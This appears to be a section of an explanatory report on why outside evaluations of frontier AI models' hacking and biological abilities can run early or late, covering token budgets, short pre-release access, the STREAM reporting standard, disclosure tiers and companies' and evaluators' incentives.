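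Low token limits affect the longest tasks most, because the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. AISI found that no model could complete its simulated company network, "The Last Ones", with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models also made better use of large budgets than older ones, so tests with a low limit understate the progress between them. Among models from the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit, so a horizon that seemed to double every eight months would instead double every five.

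UK AISI had kept the lower limit because, without it, models succeeded so often on the short tasks that the institute could no longer calculate a time horizon. That was sensible for tracking a trend, but a company or government that wants to know what an attacker could do needs the result at the higher limit.

Larger budgets seem to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. A limited budget may therefore understate a model's ability less on written biology tests than on hacking tests.

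### Short visits to unreleased models

Outside testers often have too little time to try several methods. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, some testers said they now had days with a model before its release, instead of the weeks they used to have. Many testers shared a single connection that limited how many requests they could send, so they reached the limit before they could run large tests.

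Difficult tests also cost more. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said that a client wanted a harder hacking test built on serious, unpublished flaws. To make one responsibly, he would have to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said the visits were short and the connections limited because companies give access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. He did not say that any evaluator had softened a finding, but an evaluator that needs a company's permission may find it hard to insist on more time.

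SecureBio's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows how these limits can affect a result. SecureBio had access to two unfinished versions of the model from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI had switched off the separate filters for biological content, but the model still refused many requests, including most of those in a test of protein design. SecureBio wrote that it could draw few conclusions from the remaining answers. It also had not systematically tested whether users could get round the safeguards, so it did not know whether the safeguards would stop a highly motivated person.

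Those admissions make the report more useful, because a low score caused by refusals is weak evidence of what the model knows. SecureBio's policy is to ask for versions without filters or safety training and to say publicly when its access was inadequate. Even with good access, outsiders may be testing an outdated version. AISI, for example, first tested an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview.

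### What the STREAM standard asks for

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, after consulting 23 experts from governments, non-profits, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how the testers built and graded it, how they brought out the model's ability, the scores and their uncertainty, how people did on the same test, and how the company interpreted the results.

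Under one criterion, a company reports which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether it chose them before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which novices average 60% on a multiple-choice test about laboratory problems. A model score below 60% would rule out expert skill, and a higher one would call for more testing.

Unless a company publishes the score at which its model would cross the threshold, nobody outside the company can check its verdict. If the company reports a score of 62% and places its model below the threshold, and an outside tester then gets 75%, the tester has found the model more capable than the company did. But this does not contradict the company's verdict, because the company might have accepted 75% as well. The company could also choose the cutoff after seeing the score.

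Published reports left room for different verdicts. In spring 2025 OpenAI said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level hacking challenges, although its Deep Research tool had solved 70% of them. Stein-Perlman pointed out that OpenAI had not said what would be sufficient.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed and colleagues sent each company a draft assessment and considered its objections. None of the three companies stated in its report what combination of results would have led to a different conclusion. Anthropic came closest, since it published limits for individual tests, but it did not explain how it combined them to reach a verdict. On each company's best-described test, OpenAI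 met at least part of 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind 5 of 19.

Some of the omissions changed how the results looked:

- OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the single-choice version of SecureBio's virology test. On the multi-select version, SecureBio found that o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier format had hidden the progress.
- Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores and found that the model beat them on three of six tests and was roughly level on the other three, though on one test the experts had answered a harder version.

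Neither omission proves that a verdict was wrong, since a model can beat experts on such tests and still fall short of a company's threshold. A low STREAM score is also limited evidence about a company's testing as a whole, because the standard appeared after all three reports and doesn't cover red-teaming or trials with people, such as Anthropic's planning experiment. A company could even meet every criterion with a poor test if it described the test fully.

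One reasonable defence of vague thresholds is that developers may prefer to weigh all the evidence together while the science is young. Reed and colleagues accepted this, and asked only for a set of warning results that a company could later revise. NTI (2026) set up a working group to define what a report must contain for others to reproduce a result. It was similarly cautious about scores, warning that higher scores on knowledge tests may be weak evidence of risk. The group wants evidence that the model removes an obstacle for a particular kind of attacker before inferring more risk.

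When a developer publishes safety results late, people can use the model but have no company evidence to compare with their own. Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro before it published any safety results, and critics said this broke promises it had made to the US government and at international summits. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that any such suggestion was "inaccurate" and that a fuller report would follow with the final version.

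By late August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities, as Stein-Perlman noted in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. For biological risks, a company that says this has to show that its safeguards work, rather than that its model is too weak to be dangerous. Outsiders need different evidence to check whether safeguards work.

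### What should stay secret

Publishing everything would also create risks. An attacker could learn from a detailed account of a biology test which steps are hardest and how a model helps with them. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which then score well without having the skill being tested.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) proposes three levels of disclosure. Companies would publish their main findings, their results on public tests and the limitations of their studies. They would share complete threat scenarios and detailed interpretations of results only within trusted networks, and keep their models' specific weaknesses private.

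This argument is strong for withholding test questions and descriptions of attacks, but much weaker for withholding thresholds. A statement that a score above 60% would have led to further tests would not help anyone grow a virus, yet under the forum's proposal, a company could treat it as part of the detailed interpretation and keep it from the public. Epoch AI had also doubted, in its review of biology tests, that safety explained all of the secrecy.

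STREAM avoids most of the conflict between disclosure and protecting sensitive details. A company can leave such details out without losing marks if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body publicly confirms what it has seen. The public then has to trust the independent body, which is better than having to trust only the company that wants to sell the model.

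### Reasons to understate danger, and to advertise it

A company that declares a model dangerous has to pay for safeguards, may have to delay the release, and will block some legitimate customers. McCaslin and colleagues list industries in which firms hid or distorted evidence under similar pressure. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, tobacco companies paid for favourable research, and Merck obscured data about the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx for five years. McCaslin and colleagues do not accuse any AI company of doing the same, but they argue for strict reporting before anything similar happens.

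AI companies have also weakened their voluntary promises under commercial pressure, according to a Future of Life Institute study covered in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute gave its highest grade, a C+, to Anthropic.

The opposite suspicion is that companies exaggerate danger because a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one. Curl's lead developer made this complaint about the publicity for Mythos Preview. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* gives the complaint some general support, describing companies that test a model on narrow tasks and then make sweeping claims about its abilities, which increasingly affect investment and regulation. But the paper covers abilities in general, and calling a model dangerous has drawbacks for a company that saying it reasons well does not.

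The balance between the two motives probably differs by field. A biology warning has little advertising value, since no legitimate customer wants help with a weapon and many researchers dislike the filters. A hacking warning can also help sell the model to security teams. Faster AI research may impress investors, and Anthropic announced in the prospectus for its share sale that it had met its threshold for this capability, though such a warning also helps protect a company from complaints that it hid a risk. A motive does not prove a verdict wrong, but it suggests that reassuring verdicts in biology and dramatic ones in hacking need the closest scrutiny.

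Evaluators have interests too, since they need access and some need the developers' money. SecureBio's *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* says that the organisation asks some companies to cover the cost of its tests, never lets payment depend on the result, and discloses who paid. Developers see its reports before publication and can have confidential business information removed, but not unfavourable findings. SecureBio also keeps some questions private so that it can notice if a model does suspiciously well on the ones it has shared.

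Evaluators want to keep developers friendly, but they can also gain attention and funding from an alarming result. They benefit, too, when companies accept the need for more outside testing. Staff at METR and SecureBio helped write the STREAM standard, which gives independent bodies a larger role. Readers can still judge each of the standard's criteria on its merits, because the criteria are specific.

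### Which way each cause shifts the dates

The causes do not all favour the same side:

| Cause | How the outside body looks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The company gets less out of the model than outsiders do | Early | METR's 0.51 against Anthropic's 0.21, if better elicitation explains the gap |
| The outside test is easier than a real attack | Early | AISI's networks without defenders |
| Outsiders use a small computing budget | Late | AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens |
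| Outsiders get a short visit or a model that refuses | Late | SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 |
| Outside results stay private | Late, or absent | Google DeepMind's outside biology testers |
| The company states no threshold | Neither, because nobody can compare the verdicts | OpenAI's "sufficiently succeed" |

The fifth row describes Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Outside testers examined the model for biological and chemical dangers, and only they asked it open-ended questions about chemistry. Google published only its internal results, so the public record doesn't show what the outside testers concluded or when.

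Two of these causes can affect a single test. UK AISI's April 2026 result for Mythos Preview probably understated what the model could do on the simulated network, because of the token limit. It probably also overstated what the model could do to a well-defended company, because the simulated network was an easier target than real ones, as UK AISI acknowledged. Nobody has measured either error, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.
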